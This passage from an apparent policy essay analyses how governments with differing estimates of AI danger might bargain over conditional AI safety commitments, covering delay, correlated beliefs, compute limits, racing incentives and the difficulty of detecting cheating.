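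Parties that recognise a deal is available may still delay it. The economist Muhamet Yildiz has modelled bargainers who each overestimate their own bargaining power and learn from experience during talks. In his model, they delay agreement because each side expects experience to soon change the other's mind, and patient bargainers can wait a very long time. Overconfidence alone doesn't cause the delay. The parties at the extremes in Horowitz and Quiggin's climate model hold out for a similar reason.

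In the numerical example, the pessimist should resist this temptation, because the conditional promise is worth 28.5 units to it and holding out for an unconditional promise without payment could get it at most 30. If holding out might lose the deal, the pessimist should hold out only if it is at least 95% sure of success. The optimist gives up only 0.95 units by waiting, so it is more likely to delay. A pessimist could discourage this by offering a payment that shrinks every month.

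### Where the disagreement reappears

An if-then obligation lets the parties disagree about the probability of danger, but they still need similar enough views on other questions. The table shows how far the optimist's view on each question could move, with its other views unchanged, before the optimist would refuse to sign the obligation.

| Question | Optimist's view in the example | Optimist refuses if its view is |
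|---|---|---|
| How likely is danger? | 2% | Below 0.7% |
| How many dangers does the test catch? | 80% | Below 27% |
| How often does it give a false alarm in a safe world? | 5% | Above 14.7% |
| What does the measure cost? | 10 units | Above 24.6 units |

The parties can disagree a good deal on any one of these questions and still agree to the promise. But a government's views on them are probably related. One that expects AI to be harmless is also likely to expect large profits from it and to see alarming test results as false alarms. Suppose the optimist thinks that the measure costs 20 units and that the test gives false alarms in 10% of safe worlds. It would sign if it held only one of these views, but with both it expects to lose about 0.7 units from signing, so it refuses.

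Parties that accept the test's error rates may still revise their estimates too little after a warning. Dominiak and colleagues cite research in which professional radiologists gave too little weight to predictions made by AI. In our example, a warning should move the optimist's estimate from 2% to about 25%, well above the 10% at which it breaks even on complying. If the estimate moves only halfway, it reaches 13% and the optimist still wants to comply. If it moves a third of the way, it stays just below 10%, and the pessimist has to rely on a penalty.

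Parties that limit compute will argue again about how dangerous AI is whenever better training methods force them to revise the limit. McKitrick's carbon tax had a similar problem, because the choice of multiplier depended on how harmful people thought warming was.

The default rule determines which party has to persuade the other at a review. The parties will still have almost the same disagreement by then, but they will also have test results to argue over.

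Governments can hide how much they lose through restraint more easily than they can hide a test result. A state that wants a larger payment can exaggerate its loss, and nobody can audit the value of an AI model that doesn't exist yet. If the loss grows later, even a government that honestly accepted the original figure will dispute it.

These disputes are generally easier to handle than the one they replace, because laboratories can measure some false-alarm rates and accountants can estimate some costs, while nobody can measure the probability of extinction. But if a danger gives no warning, the parties have nothing to measure and must argue about that probability again.

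### What these designs never addressed

Parties that agree about the danger can still fail to cooperate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, the twenty groups with an uncertain target accepted the same odds and could compare pledges. All of them failed because individuals left it to others to contribute. The numerical example rules out such free-riding, but an agreement among a dozen states would face it, and a well-chosen trigger would not stop it.

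Rivalry over relative position is a separate obstacle. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the view that the first country to control AI as capable as the best human experts could dominate all the others. In the paper's illustration of this view, two countries get 3 units each if neither races and 2 each if both do, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Two governments that both put the risk of catastrophe at 40% could still race if they feared defeat more.

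Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view, arguing that winning may not bring domination and that racing increases several dangers, including a preventive war by a country afraid of losing. This could persuade an optimist as the term is used here, because a government that dismisses the idea of AI escaping human control may still fear a nuclear-armed rival. But the argument supports cooperation in general, whether or not an agreement has triggers or end dates.

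Finally, none of the four devices detects cheating. Suppose the optimist has received a warning and now puts the danger at 25%. It will still refuse to act if it thinks the chance that the pessimist is secretly ignoring the warning is above about 59%, because the measure fails unless both take it. The pessimist would tolerate up to about an 89% chance that the optimist is cheating. If cheating also brought a military advantage, each would need to be much more confident that the other was complying, and only inspectors who can find hidden computers could provide that confidence.
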